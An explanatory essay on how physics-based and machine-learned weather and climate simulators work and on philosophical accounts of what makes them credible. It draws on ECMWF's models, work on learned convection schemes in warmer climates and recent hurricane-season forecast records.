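# Credibility of machine-learned simulators that are not derived from physical laws

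## How physics-based and machine-learned weather models work

A simulator is a computer program that imitates how a system changes over time. It starts with a description of the system at one moment, applies a rule to get the description a little later, and repeats. For most of the history of computing, scientists took that rule from theory by writing down the equations that govern the system and programming a computer to solve them approximately. In recent years, researchers have also built machine-learned simulators, in which a training procedure fits the rule to a large body of data rather than deriving it from physical law. Some of these are very accurate, but people disagree about what justifies relying on them, especially in conditions that the data did not cover.

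Weather forecasting is the most developed case. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation that produces global forecasts, runs a physics-based model called the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) and a machine-learned one called the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). It upgraded the two together on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). Higgs (2026) points out on a University of Reading blog that both kinds of model often have the same inputs and outputs, which are fields of temperature, wind and pressure on a grid. They differ in how they calculate the outputs from the inputs.

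### A physics-based forecast

*The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) traces physics-based forecasting to Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes. At the turn of the twentieth century, they proposed treating the weather as an initial value problem, in which forecasters establish the current state of the atmosphere and then use the laws of physics to calculate how it will change. Nobody could do the arithmetic fast enough without computers. A group in Princeton ran the first computer simulations of past weather in 1950, and a Stockholm group made the first real-time forecasts in 1954, but computers did not become powerful enough for the full set of equations until the 1970s.

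The equations mostly express conservation laws. Conservation of momentum is Newton's second law applied to air. The wind speeds up, slows down or turns in response to pressure differences and the Coriolis effect of the Earth's rotation. Conservation of energy governs temperature, which changes when air expands or is compressed, when it absorbs or emits radiation, and when its water changes state. The Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Weather forecasting models* explains that evaporation cools the air and condensation heats it. Conservation of mass means that air leaving one region must enter another. The ideal gas law relates pressure, density and temperature. Together, these equations determine how each quantity changes from one instant to the next.

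ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) gives the exact form that the IFS uses. In words, its equation for the horizontal wind reads:

rate of change of wind = transport by the wind itself + Coriolis term + pressure-gradient term + P + K

K is a small smoothing term. P stands for everything that happens at scales too fine for the model to represent. The operational version also uses the hydrostatic approximation, which assumes that the pressure at any height exactly balances the weight of the air above.

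No one can solve these equations by hand, so modellers discretise them, replacing the continuous atmosphere with a grid of points in stacked layers and continuous time with short steps. Grid points in the IFS ensemble lie about 9 km apart. To move air around, the program traces the air that will reach each grid point at the end of a step back to its position at the start, and estimates its properties there by interpolating between neighbouring points. This method permits relatively long time steps, which saves computing, but interpolation does not preserve totals, and ECMWF states that the scheme cannot conserve mass locally or globally. The error is very small for the air as a whole but larger for patchy quantities such as cloud. The IFS therefore applies a "mass fixer" to moisture and cloud after the transport step. It compares their global mass before and after the step and removes the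 discrepancy, making the biggest corrections where the interpolation was probably worst.

Many important processes fall between the grid points. A single cumulus cloud, for example, is far smaller than 9 km across. Modellers represent such processes with parameterisations, simplified formulas that estimate the combined effect of a small-scale process from the variables on the grid. ECMWF's *Atmospheric physics*, a guide for forecast users, lists radiation, convection, clouds, turbulent mixing and the drag of small hills among the processes represented this way. Near the ground, a formula estimates how much heat turbulence carries between the surface and the lowest air. These formulas vary in how closely they follow basic physics. According to Bauer and colleagues, those for radiation rest on small-scale physics that holds at any grid spacing, while those for deep convection depend critically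 on the spacing used. Theory does not determine all the numbers in the formulas, and modellers tune some of them to make the output match observations, so even a physics-based model is partly fitted to data.

The program needs a starting state before it can run, and observations alone do not supply one because satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations measure different things at scattered places and times. Data assimilation fills the gaps by combining the observations with a short forecast from the previous cycle, called the first guess. For example, the first guess for some place might be 10 °C with a typical error of 1 °C, while a thermometer there reads 13 °C with a typical error of 2 °C. Weighting each by the inverse of its squared error gives 10.6 °C, which is closer to the forecast because the forecast is more reliable. A version called 4D-Var, which ECMWF introduced in 1997,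 does this for the whole atmosphere at once. It searches for the sequence of atmospheric states over several hours that best fits both the first guess and the observations, using the model's equations to link each state to the next. The result is the "analysis", the best available estimate of the current state.

Forecast models change every year or so, so old analyses are not comparable with new ones. A reanalysis avoids this problem by running one fixed model and assimilation system over decades of archived observations. The main reanalysis is ECMWF's ERA5. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) notes that ERA5 uses a model version that ECMWF ran for daily forecasting in 2016. ERA5 has hourly values for every variable at every grid point, including places where nobody was measuring, and nearly all machine-learned weather models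 are trained on it.

Weather is chaotic, so small errors in the starting state grow until, at long enough lead times (the interval between the start of a forecast and the moment it describes), a single run is no longer informative about details. Forecasters therefore run the model many times, perturbing the starting state within its known uncertainty and adding random perturbations to the model's calculations. A single run is called a deterministic forecast, and the set of runs is called an ensemble forecast. The fraction of runs, or members, with rain at a given place serves as the probability of rain there. These probabilities are calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

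### A machine-learned forecast

A machine-learned model starts from the same kind of analysis. Its state vector, x(t), is a list of numbers describing the atmosphere at time t. FGN, the Google DeepMind model that Alet and colleagues describe, uses six variables at each of 13 heights plus six at the surface, or 84 numbers for every point on a quarter-degree grid. The grid has about a million points, so x(t) has about 87 million entries.

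The model is a function that takes the two most recent states and returns the next:

x(t + 6h) = f( x(t), x(t − 6h); θ )

Here f is a neural network and θ is the set of its adjustable numbers, or weights. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) reports 229 million weights for an ensemble version of ECMWF's system. The network also receives fixed or predictable inputs, such as terrain height, a land-sea map, incoming sunlight and the time of day.

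At the outset the weights are random and the output is nonsense. Training proceeds by taking a date from ERA5, feeding in the states at that hour and six hours earlier, and comparing the output with the ERA5 state six hours later. A formula called the loss turns the mismatch into one number. For the first generation of these models it was the squared error:

loss = average over dates, places and variables of a × (predicted value − ERA5 value)²

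with a factor a that sets how much each variable counts. Calculus shows which small change in each weight would lower the loss, the training program makes that change, and the cycle repeats. The first stage for Lang and colleagues took 300,000 such updates on the years 1979 to 2017.

To reach ten days, the program feeds the output back in as input and applies the same function 40 times, so errors in one step carry into the next. Developers therefore add a later stage of training in which the network runs for several steps before they compute the loss; Lang and colleagues go up to 12 steps, or 72 hours. They then finish the training on recent operational analyses, because the model will start from these in daily use. The model's accuracy depends closely on which analyses it was trained on. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that when ECMWF tested the first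 version of AIFS on analyses from the newly upgraded IFS, its errors in near-surface temperature rose by up to 20%. Further training on the new analyses removed nearly all of that increase.

Some networks are graph networks, which place the data on a mesh of nodes covering the globe. Each node updates its values using those of the nodes connected to it. FGN uses a graph network to carry information from the latitude–longitude grid to a coarser mesh and back. In a transformer, each location takes a weighted combination of information from other locations, with weights that depend on the data. AIFS Single v2, ECMWF's current deterministic model, uses graph networks at its input and output and a transformer for the main processing in between. Hybrids of this kind are now common. None of these designs solves an equation of motion, which is why they need so little computing. One 15-day FGN forecast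 takes just under a minute on a single specialised chip.

### Why squared error gives an average

Suppose that, given everything known today, tomorrow's temperature somewhere will be either 30 °C or 40 °C, with equal probability. Perhaps a front will arrive in time, perhaps not. A model must name one number, c, and training penalises it by the squared error. The expected penalty is

½(c − 30)² + ½(c − 40)²

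which is smallest at c = 35, where it equals 25. Forecasting 30 would be exactly right half the time and still cost 50 on average. So training pushes the model towards 35 °C, a temperature that never occurs. This holds in general: whatever the distribution of outcomes, the single value with the least expected squared error is the conditional mean, the average of all outcomes possible given the present state.

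The same arithmetic blurs forecast maps. If a storm might be in either of two places, forecasting a weak storm spread across both gives the lowest expected error. A sharp storm forecast in the wrong place is penalised twice, for predicting a storm where there was none and for missing the real one. Six hours ahead, the possible outcomes hardly differ and their average still looks like weather, but over several days they spread apart. Lang and colleagues compared maps of wind about 1.5 km up, forecast one day and ten days ahead. By day ten, the version of AIFS trained on squared error had visibly lost fine detail, while the physics-based IFS had not. A smooth forecast can still have a lower average error than a realistic one, so reducing error and producing realistic weather can be competing aims. *What is a realistic forecast?* (Ben-Bouallègue, 2026) discusses this as a trade-off between accuracy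 and activity, which is how much a forecast varies.

### How learned ensembles avoid it

A weather model trained to minimize squared error tends to predict the average of the possible futures, and running it from many slightly different starting points does not fix this. The first learned ensembles relied mainly on collections of such models, and their forecasts tended to stay too close together. To address this, developers changed the training so that each run of the network produces one possible future instead of the average.

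Diffusion models do this by removing noise. GenCast, from Google DeepMind, starts each step from random noise and refines it over several passes through the network into a plausible next state, given the two states before. Different noise yields a different state, so in the example above some runs would give 30 °C and others 40 °C. The repeated passes slow the forecast. FGN needs only one pass per step and produces a 15-day forecast eight times faster.

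Other models, FGN among them, train directly on a probabilistic score. ECMWF's current example is AIFS ENS v2, which generates 51 forecasts of 15 days four times a day, according to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2* (2026). The usual score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). In FGN's training the network produces two samples, x₁ and x₂, from different random noise, and the penalty against the true value y is

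½( |x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y| ) − ½ |x₁ − x₂|

The first part of the penalty grows with the samples' distance from the truth, and the second reduces the penalty as the samples get further from each other. A network that predicts 35 °C both times gets a penalty of 5, whether the temperature turns out to be 30 or 40 °C. Suppose another network draws 30 or 40 at random, independently each time. Half the time the two draws differ and the penalty is zero. A quarter of the time both are right and the penalty is also zero. In the remaining quarter both are wrong and the penalty is 10. The average is 2.5, so training favours drawing from the two possible temperatures over predicting 35 °C, which never occurs.

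If one sample happens to equal the truth, the formula gives a penalty of zero wherever the other one lies. Lang and colleagues found this flaw and fixed it by mixing in a little of an older version of the score that does not have it. The score is also calculated separately for each place, so a network might in principle get every town's probabilities right while producing maps that make no sense as a whole. To guard against this, FGN uses just 32 random numbers to steer the entire network at each step, so that the members differ in coherent, globe-wide patterns. It also pools the results of four separately trained networks to reflect uncertainty about the model itself.

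### What the learned model lacks

According to Ben-Bouallègue, physics-based modellers mainly deduce their rules from theory, while machine learning induces them from examples. Lai, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Climate Physics and Simulations*, call the learned models "physics-free". That label fits the learned rules better than the training data, since ERA5 is partly the output of a physics-based model.

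Every term in the IFS's wind equation has a meaning and a derivation. If the wind at some point is too strong, a scientist can check whether the pressure-gradient term or the turbulence formula is responsible. Physicists can also test the model's approximations one by one. For example, they can isolate a parameterisation of cloud droplets and compare it with a dedicated experiment, or check that the numerical solution converges as the grid gets finer. AIFS instead has weights, set to whatever values lowered the loss in training, and none of them can be derived from Newton's laws. Physicists can test the behaviour of a learned model as a whole, but at least in its basic form, it has no ready-made parts with defined physical roles to test separately.

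Even the physics-based IFS does not conserve mass exactly, but its developers know which total should stay fixed, so they can measure the error and correct it. An ordinary training loss does not require a machine-learned model to conserve mass. In a physics-based model, condensation takes water out of the vapour, releases heat and supplies the rain. AIFS ENS v2 outputs rainfall but does not feed it into the next step, and it has no equation that makes humidity fall by the amount that rained out. The network may reproduce this relation well because it holds in the training data, but the design does not guarantee it, so it has to be tested. Developers can add constraints. Clare and colleagues report that AIFS now has limits that stop rainfall from going negative and keep fractions within their proper range, although these limits do not enforce conservation. Some groups build hybrids that keep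 the equations of motion and learn only the rest.

### Validation, credibility and adequacy for purpose

Scientists who evaluate simulators usually separate verification from validation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) defines. Verification means checking whether the program's output is close to the true solution of the model's equations. Validation means checking whether the model represents the real system well enough for its intended use, mostly by comparing its output with observations. A purely learned model has no equations of motion to solve, so there is little to verify in this sense, and its evaluation depends almost entirely on validation. Weather forecasters, however, use "verification" to mean comparing forecasts with what happened, and in machine learning "validation" means a test on data held back from training. Credibility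 is the extent to which people have good reason to rely on a model's output for a particular use.

The philosopher Wendy Parker argues in *Model Evaluation* (2020) that evaluators should test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. Every model contains assumptions that its makers know to be false, and she warns that talk of confirming a model as a whole, for example after a successful forecast, encourages unwarranted trust in its other results. In her stronger sense of adequacy, a model is adequate for a purpose in a given type of use if people who use it in that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. Her example is a model of storm surge, the rise in sea level that a hurricane brings to a coast, used to predict whether the water at particular places will pass hazardous levels within 48 hours. The type of use includes who runs the model (forecasters at the US National Hurricane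 Center), the procedure they follow, and the circumstances, including working computers and a climate like today's. Evidence that the model is adequate for this use does not automatically carry over to another coast, a different question or a warmer climate.

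## The view that credibility comes from known laws and tested approximations

Governments rely on projections of the climate in 2100, although nobody can check these against past cases as forecasters can check a storm-surge model against past storms. A common defence of this reliance is that the models' equations come from laws that physicists have tested in many other settings, and that the approximations have a long record of use. On this view, a simulator fitted only to data starts with less credibility, however well it scores on the cases that people can check.

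### How theory supports results that nobody can check

The philosopher Eric Winsberg developed an early version of this view in *Sanctioning Models* (1999). By "sanctioning" a simulation, he means establishing that its results deserve belief. He pointed out that philosophers of science had mostly studied how scientists justify theories and had neglected how they apply them. Someone who simulates a thunderstorm takes fluid dynamics for granted rather than testing it, and wants to know whether to believe the simulation's results about the storm.

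The theory alone cannot establish a simulation's credibility, because many steps separate it from the output. Winsberg's dissertation, *Simulation and the Philosophy of Science*, describes these steps as a hierarchy of models. For a weather forecast, the mechanical model might treat the atmosphere as a thin layer of gas on a rotating sphere, and the dynamical model would then give the equations of motion for that gas. Ad hoc models cover what the equations leave out, such as clouds smaller than the grid cells. A computational model turns these into a program. Finally, forecasters use the output to form a model of the phenomena, concluding, for example, that a front will arrive on Tuesday. Since the steps add assumptions that are not in the theory, Winsberg thinks simulation needs its own account of justification.

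In his version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Winsberg calls these inferences downward, motley and autonomous. They are downward because they go from accepted theory to particular events. They are motley because they also depend on numerical methods, parameterisations, fictions and a great deal of trial and error. By "autonomous" he means that scientists cannot justify the results entirely by comparing them with observations, which are usually sparse or unavailable where simulations are used.

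Humidity shows why theory is supposed to help in conditions nobody has observed. The maximum amount of water vapour in air rises by roughly 7% for each degree Celsius of warming. Physicists derive this rule, the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, from thermodynamics and have confirmed it in laboratories over a much wider range of temperatures than occurs in weather. In a world 4 °C warmer, the maximum would be about 31% higher (1.07⁴ ≈ 1.31), and the evidence for the relation does not depend on observing that world. A physics-based climate model includes the relation as an equation. A model fitted to today's weather may approximate the relation well over the temperatures in its training data, but the fitting does not constrain what the model does at higher temperatures.

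Winsberg (2009), in *A tale of two methods*, argues that simulations differ from experiments in the background knowledge that people rely on when they argue that a result applies to the world.

Theory does not justify the fictions and numerical tricks, so Winsberg added a second source of credibility in papers from 2003 and 2006. He borrowed it from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who had argued that laboratory instruments and procedures earn trust through long use and can keep it when the theories around them change. Winsberg thinks model-building techniques earn trust in much the same way and come to "carry their own credentials". One of his examples is artificial viscosity. A shock wave in a gas is far thinner than a grid cell, so a straightforward program produces false ripples around it. Modellers add a friction-like term that spreads the shock over a few cells. No real fluid has this friction,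 but the technique works across a wide range of flows. Winsberg concludes that a modelling principle can be reliable without being even approximately true.

### Fields with and without firm theory

If theory makes simulations credible beyond the data, they should be less credible in fields that have little theory. Coveney and Highfield (2020) argue this in *When We Can Trust Computers (and When We Can't)*. They consider computer models powerful in parts of science and engineering that are relatively simple and firmly based on theory, but warn that computers can create an illusion of objectivity in biology, medicine and the social sciences.

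Coveney and Highfield are especially doubtful about machine learning in those fields. With many variables, no realistic dataset covers all the possible combinations. Ten variables with ten possible values each already give ten billion. Chance correlations also multiply as datasets grow, and they are hard to tell from real ones without a theory. They conclude that a network with many adjustable numbers can match the available data and still have little or no predictive power beyond the range of that data, because it ignores the structure of the system.

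The atmosphere does not fit this division neatly, because its theory is firm and yet learned models also forecast it well, though mostly within the range of past weather. Coveney and Highfield also criticise physics-based models. They suspect that scientists who trust their theory sometimes test their simulations less than they should. They cite work by Coveney and others on the generalised Bernoulli map, a very simple chaotic system, in which rounding on digital computers produced errors of up to 20%. From this they infer that simulations of all chaotic systems, including weather, contain sizeable errors that nobody has noticed. One simple map is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Forecasters compare their output with observations every day, which limits how large an unnoticed error in a weather forecast could be, although climate projections have no such check.

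### Kawamleh's argument about learned parameterisations

In *Can Machines Learn How Clouds Work?* (2021), the philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh applies the view to climate models that are only partly machine-learned. Climate models typically have grid cells 50 to 100 km across, which are too large to resolve clouds and convection (the rising of warm air and sinking of cold air), so they approximate the effects of these processes with formulas called parameterisations. Some researchers have replaced these formulas with neural networks while keeping the equations of motion for the large-scale flow. Kawamleh argues that the replacement makes projections less reliable.

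In her account, a traditional parameterisation represents a process indirectly, through a closure assumption, which is a hypothesis about how the small-scale process depends on the variables on the grid. One common assumption was that cumulus convection occurs only where the air is unstable in a particular way. Observers can test such a hypothesis without running a climate model. A 1979 study found that instability and convective activity were inversely related, which lowered confidence in projections from models that used the assumption.

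A cloud-resolving model is a better option but takes much more computation, because its grid is fine enough to simulate large convective clouds directly. Kawamleh credits such models with progress on whether changes in clouds will amplify warming or dampen it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change could not say in 2001. By its fifth assessment it judged amplification likely, and she cites a study that attributes the improvement to high-resolution models of cloud processes.

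Researchers train the neural networks on the output of cloud-resolving models, hoping to get the same benefit with less computation. But the networks are trained only to match that output. Many different functions could match it on the training data and diverge elsewhere, and a network has no closure assumption to test. The main evidence is therefore the quality of the match, which Kawamleh considers weak because the network was trained to improve it. Modellers may also have already tuned the cloud-resolving model to observations. A good match may therefore reflect overfitting, in which a model reproduces the peculiarities of its training data instead of the general relationship behind them. She concludes that there is little reason to expect the match to last in a changed climate.

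### The early tests in warmer climates

Kawamleh supports this with a table of four studies from 2018 to 2020, all of which she marks "No" for generalisation. The studies are now dated, and their networks were small by current standards. Their results are also more complicated than four failures to generalise.

Kawamleh's main case is Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine (2018), *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models*. They simulated an ocean-covered planet, using a global model with a small cloud-resolving model inside each column. They trained a network of about half a million weights on one simulated year, or roughly 140 million examples, and replaced the cloud model with it. The new global model ran stably for years of simulated time, and the network was about 20 times faster than the cloud model. The new model also nearly conserved energy, although the training didn't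 require it to. Kawamleh is unimpressed by this, because a network that closely copies an energy-conserving simulation will nearly conserve energy on similar inputs.

Rasp and colleagues next changed the ocean temperatures. When they warmed some regions and cooled others by up to 3 °C, the network still gave a heating pattern close to the cloud-resolving model's. When they warmed the whole ocean by 4 °C, it failed. The tropical rain belt blurred, and unrealistic patterns appeared in the lower atmosphere. A network trained only on the warmer planet did well at the equator in the original climate but failed at the poles, which were colder than anything in its training data. They then trained a network on half a year of data from each climate. It worked in both, and also at levels of warming in between, which were not in its training data.

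O'Gorman and Dwyer (2018), in *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection*, used a random forest instead of a neural network. A random forest sorts each new case into groups of similar training cases and returns an average of their outcomes, so it cannot produce a value outside the range of its training data. They trained it to imitate a conventional convection scheme in two simulated climates with average surface temperatures of about 15 °C and 22 °C. It failed to capture the effects of warming when trained on the cooler climate alone, but succeeded when trained on both. It also succeeded when trained on the warmer climate alone, because conditions outside the tropics in that climate resembled the tropics of the cooler one.

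The other two entries add less. Yuval and O'Gorman (2020), in *Stable machine-learning parameterization of subgrid processes for climate modeling*, mainly tested whether a random forest would run stably and which grid spacings suited it best. On warming, they cite the two 2018 studies for the conclusion that the training data must include both climates. Scher and Messori studied networks trained on Lorenz systems (small sets of equations used as toy examples of chaos), not a cloud scheme.

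These results support Kawamleh's warning about training in one climate and predicting a much warmer one, but they fit her explanation less well. The network that Rasp and colleagues trained on both climates represents convection no more than their single-climate network does, yet only the two-climate network works at 4 °C of warming. Missing process representation therefore cannot be the whole reason for the failure, and the range of the training data must matter a great deal. A defender of Kawamleh could answer that the warm-climate data came from a physics-based simulation, since nobody can observe the future. That is a good answer, but it shifts the argument from what the learned scheme represents to where its training data came from.

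### Putting physical knowledge into the inputs

Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2024), in *Climate-invariant machine learning*, looked for a way to do without warm-climate data. In earlier work, Beucler and others had forced a network to obey conservation laws almost exactly, but its errors in a warmer climate remained. This time they changed the inputs. They replaced specific humidity (the mass of water vapour per kilogram of air), whose range grows quickly as the climate warms, with relative humidity (the vapour present as a fraction of the maximum), which stays mostly between 0 and 1 in any climate. They also replaced temperature with a measure of how buoyant a rising plume of moist air would be.

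With inputs like these, learned schemes trained on a planet 4 °C colder than the present stayed accurate on one 4 °C warmer. The networks still contained no closure assumption of the kind Kawamleh describes, so a modest amount of well-placed physical knowledge seems to help a great deal. But Beucler and colleagues ran these tests offline, feeding each scheme states from existing simulations and scoring its outputs. Inside a running climate model, a scheme's errors alter the states it receives next. Yuval and O'Gorman found that on coarser grids their random forest scored better offline but performed worse in the running model.

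Researchers are still working on extrapolation. *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering and evaluation* (2025) notes that learned parameterisations often extrapolate poorly, and tests relative humidity as an input in a warmer climate. *CERA* (2025) develops another method for improving extrapolation and applies it to a simulated ocean 4 °C warmer. *Beyond the Training Data* (2025) mixes learned and conventional parameterisations, so that conventional physics is available where the network's confidence is low. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) argues that climate emulators must handle out-of-distribution conditions (those unlike anything in their training data). It also cites a reported success, a learned sea-ice model that its developers describe as generalising across climates.

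### A line between kinds of model, or a difference of degree?

Physics-based models are partly fitted too, since modellers tune their parameterisations. Kawamleh accepts that heavy tuning weakens the case for trusting a model in a different climate. Differences between convection schemes are also a leading reason why climate models disagree about future warming. Fitting also extends beyond parameterisations. Winsberg notes that modellers sometimes choose a model's equations so that errors from the grid cancel out, and ECMWF's mass fixer corrects the total mass without simulating any physical process.

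Representing a process does not guarantee that a scheme gets it right. Rasp and colleagues also ran their simulated planet with a conventional parameterisation, which produced two tropical rain belts where the cloud-resolving model had one, with too much drizzle and too few extremes. The learned scheme was closer to the cloud-resolving model on all of these. It was also closer when they warmed some regions and cooled others, a test outside its training data. The benchmark was a simulation, not the real atmosphere, but Kawamleh herself regards cloud-resolving models as the better guide. Observations also counted against the closure assumption she uses as an example, although it was physically motivated and open to independent tests.

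Physics-based and purely learned models therefore both have fitted or fictional parts, but they differ greatly in how much of their content has support from outside the data used to fit them. In a physics-based model, the conservation laws have a great deal of this support, the formulas for radiation have a good deal, and those for deep convection have much less. The weights of a purely learned model have almost none of their own, although physics may influence them indirectly through the training data. The difference is one of degree, but it can be large enough to matter in practice.

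Kawamleh's worry about a changed climate concerned one component of a model that kept its equations of motion. The worry applies more strongly to AIFS, which has no such equations. It matters much less for a ten-day forecast, which starts from a fresh analysis and usually concerns weather much like that of recent decades.

### Whether learned methods could earn credentials

Machine-learned simulators might be able to gain credibility from Winsberg's second source. Artificial viscosity became credible because it worked, even though no fluid behaves that way, and a training method could perhaps become credible for the same reason. Winsberg's emphasis on theory need not rule this out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Wendy Parker's objection that his account concentrates on sciences where theory drives the simulation. The account describes how physics-based models came to deserve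 trust, but it does not show that this is the only way.

The work on climate-invariant inputs looks like the start of such a record. Beucler and colleagues ranked candidate inputs by how well they carried over from the cold climate to the present one in a single atmospheric model. The ranking also held at 4 °C of warming and in other models, which is some evidence that the technique works beyond the case in which they developed it.

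Neural networks are generally harder to credit in this way. Modellers know which error artificial viscosity is meant to suppress, and they can test it on shock problems that have exact solutions. Beucler and colleagues found that different ways of training a network on the same data could give drastically different predictions outside those data. Many good results in familiar conditions would therefore be weak evidence that the same method works in unfamiliar ones. According to the 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, even a technique that scientists may call self-vindicating does not automatically become trustworthy through use. A learned method would need successes outside its training range. For a much warmer climate, researchers can at present look for such successes mainly in physics-based simulations, so the method's credibility there would still depend on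 those simulations.

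## The view that a record of verified forecasts is enough

Anyone can check a weather forecast when the day comes. Some philosophers think that a long run of successful forecasts can justify belief in the next one, even if nobody can explain how the model produced it.

### Reliability without inspection

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed this view under the name computational reliabilism. They start from a difficulty that affects every kind of simulation. A forecast involves far more calculations than a person could read through, so nobody can check every step behind the result. Philosophers call such a process epistemically opaque. Both the IFS and AIFS are opaque in this sense. If people had to check every step before they could reasonably believe the output, they could not reasonably believe any large simulation.

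The philosopher Alvin Goldman held that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. He compared this to an espresso machine: a good cup from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next will be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable one is luck. Durán and Formanek apply the idea to simulations, and argue that a belief is justified if a reliable simulation led someone to it. On this account, someone who expects rain on Thursday because a reliable model forecast it doesn't need to know how the model works for the belief to be justified.

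Goldman's theory requires only that the process be reliable. Durán and Formanek add that anyone who calls a simulation reliable must be able to defend the methods they used to establish this. For example, a simulation may depend on random numbers, and its results should not be trusted if those numbers are not really random. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. In weather forecasting, it includes thermometers and satellites, and also a physics-based model whenever forecasters score their predictions against an analysis instead of raw observations.

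### What a learned weather model can offer

Durán and Formanek accept four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge.

They regard verification and validation as the strongest. A learned weather model can be validated extensively, but it solves no equations of motion, so there is little to verify beyond whether the code does what its developers intended.

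Robustness analysis means checking whether models with different structures give the same result. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy, one tracking individuals and the other tracking local populations linked by travel. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, which suggests that the timing did not result from a quirk of either model. Learned weather models also differ in structure, but nearly all were trained on ERA5, so they could share an error from that data. Agreement between a learned model and a physics-based one is better evidence, though not fully independent, because ERA5 was made partly with a physics-based model.

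Learned models have a short history. The Met Office, the UK's national weather service, ran its first operational numerical forecast on 2 November 1965, while Google DeepMind released its hurricane model only in June 2025.

The evidence on expert knowledge is mixed. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Google's engineers worked closely with scientists at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) on the model. But McGovern (2025) reports that US forecasters' worries included the scarcity of extreme events in the training data, reliance on the models beyond the conditions they were trained for, and the difficulty of understanding how they work internally. Durán and Formanek consider expert opinion rather weak evidence by itself, because it can be idiosyncratic.

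The account also gives no method for combining the four kinds of evidence and no range of conditions over which the resulting verdict holds, as Buijsman and Durán (2024) acknowledge in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*. Users have to find that range case by case, as researchers did when they tested learned convection schemes in warmer climates.

### The hurricane seasons of 2025 and 2026

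Hurricanes provide a public test. Forecasters separately score a model's predictions of a storm's track (where its centre goes) and intensity (its maximum wind speed).

Google DeepMind's model learned from global weather data and about 45 years of tropical cyclone records. heise online's *AI beats meteorologists* reports a preliminary analysis of the 2025 season by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami. He found that the model's average five-day track error was 165 nautical miles (about 305 km), compared with about 360 nautical miles for the Global Forecast System, the main US physics-based model. The Global Forecast System had a particularly poor year, so the gap exaggerates the general difference between learned and physics-based models.

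The official figures are less dramatic. The National Hurricane Center found that its forecasters generally beat most of the models in 2025, but that the average of DeepMind's ensemble was slightly better than they were at short range. The forecasters had begun to consult DeepMind's output during the season, so their forecasts were not independent of it. According to slides from NOAA, the US agency that includes the center, DeepMind's track forecasts for Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica that October, were comparable to or slightly better than the official ones and considerably better than those of any other single model.

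Results for intensity varied much more between learned models. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) cites an analysis by James Franklin, a former NHC forecasting chief, that ranked DeepMind first for both track and intensity in the Atlantic and the Pacific. ECMWF's AIFS had lower track errors than ECMWF's physics-based model. But Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that AIFS had essentially no skill on intensity, meaning essentially no improvement over a simple baseline forecast. A likely cause is the blurring that comes from training on squared error. The strongest winds also occupy an area too small for a coarse grid to resolve.

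Intensity was hard for everyone to forecast that year. The NHC's official intensity errors were above their five-year average, particularly when storms strengthened rapidly, although its forecasters predicted rapid strengthening better than the models they consulted.

DeepMind's hurricane model kept its lead in track forecasting in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports Franklin's figures for the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific up to 6 September. The model outperformed all other publicly available track guidance and the NHC's official forecast. A second good season matters because one season contains few storms, so a model can do well partly by luck.

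### Adoption by weather agencies and confidence among the public

Weather agencies have responded to this evidence at different speeds. ECMWF runs AIFS operationally beside the IFS. According to the U.S. National Weather Service, the NHC and its partners tested the new learned models before using them for operational decisions, and forecasters began treating them as guidance during the 2025 season as they gained experience. They could view DeepMind's forecasts alongside those of AI-GEFS, a learned ensemble from NOAA. The Met Office uses machine learning within its forecasting process but has no purely learned model in its operational output. It runs each proposed upgrade alongside the existing system before switching over, so the new version has a record before the public depends on it.

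The Met Office also surveyed more than 6,000 UK adults. TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast* reports that 11% were "very confident" in machine-learned forecasts and 30% in traditional ones. The Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods* reports that about 80% would be confident making decisions with physics-based forecasts and about 40% with potential AI forecasts. It also reports that 78% expected physics-based forecasts to be accurate, compared with 45% for AI forecasts.

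Part of the gap is uncertainty. About a fifth of respondents did not know how accurate AI forecasts would be, compared with under 1% for physics-based ones, according to the Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts*. Edward Pope, who led the research, considers this scepticism rational because the public has had little direct experience of such forecasts. The survey measures what people believe about learned models, not how reliable the models are. Still, a computational reliabilist could agree with Pope, since people with no record to judge by have little reason for confidence.

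### Why weather suits this view

A good test score supports trust only under certain conditions. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain that accuracy on a test set is an unbiased estimate of future accuracy if the test cases come from the same distribution as future cases and the developers never used them to choose the model. Developers can easily break the second condition by testing repeatedly and keeping the version that scores best. Weather forecasting avoids this problem because nobody can tune a model to observations that do not exist yet. Forecasts can also be tested every day against dense observations, and rival models can be tested on the same weather.

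Meeting the first condition is harder. Grote and colleagues describe several ways in which conditions in use can depart from those in testing, or in which a good score can mislead:

- The world may change. Some early symptoms of COVID-19 lost their predictive value as the virus mutated. The climate changes slowly by comparison, but the data fed to a weather model can change overnight, which is why AIFS needed further training when ECMWF upgraded the IFS.
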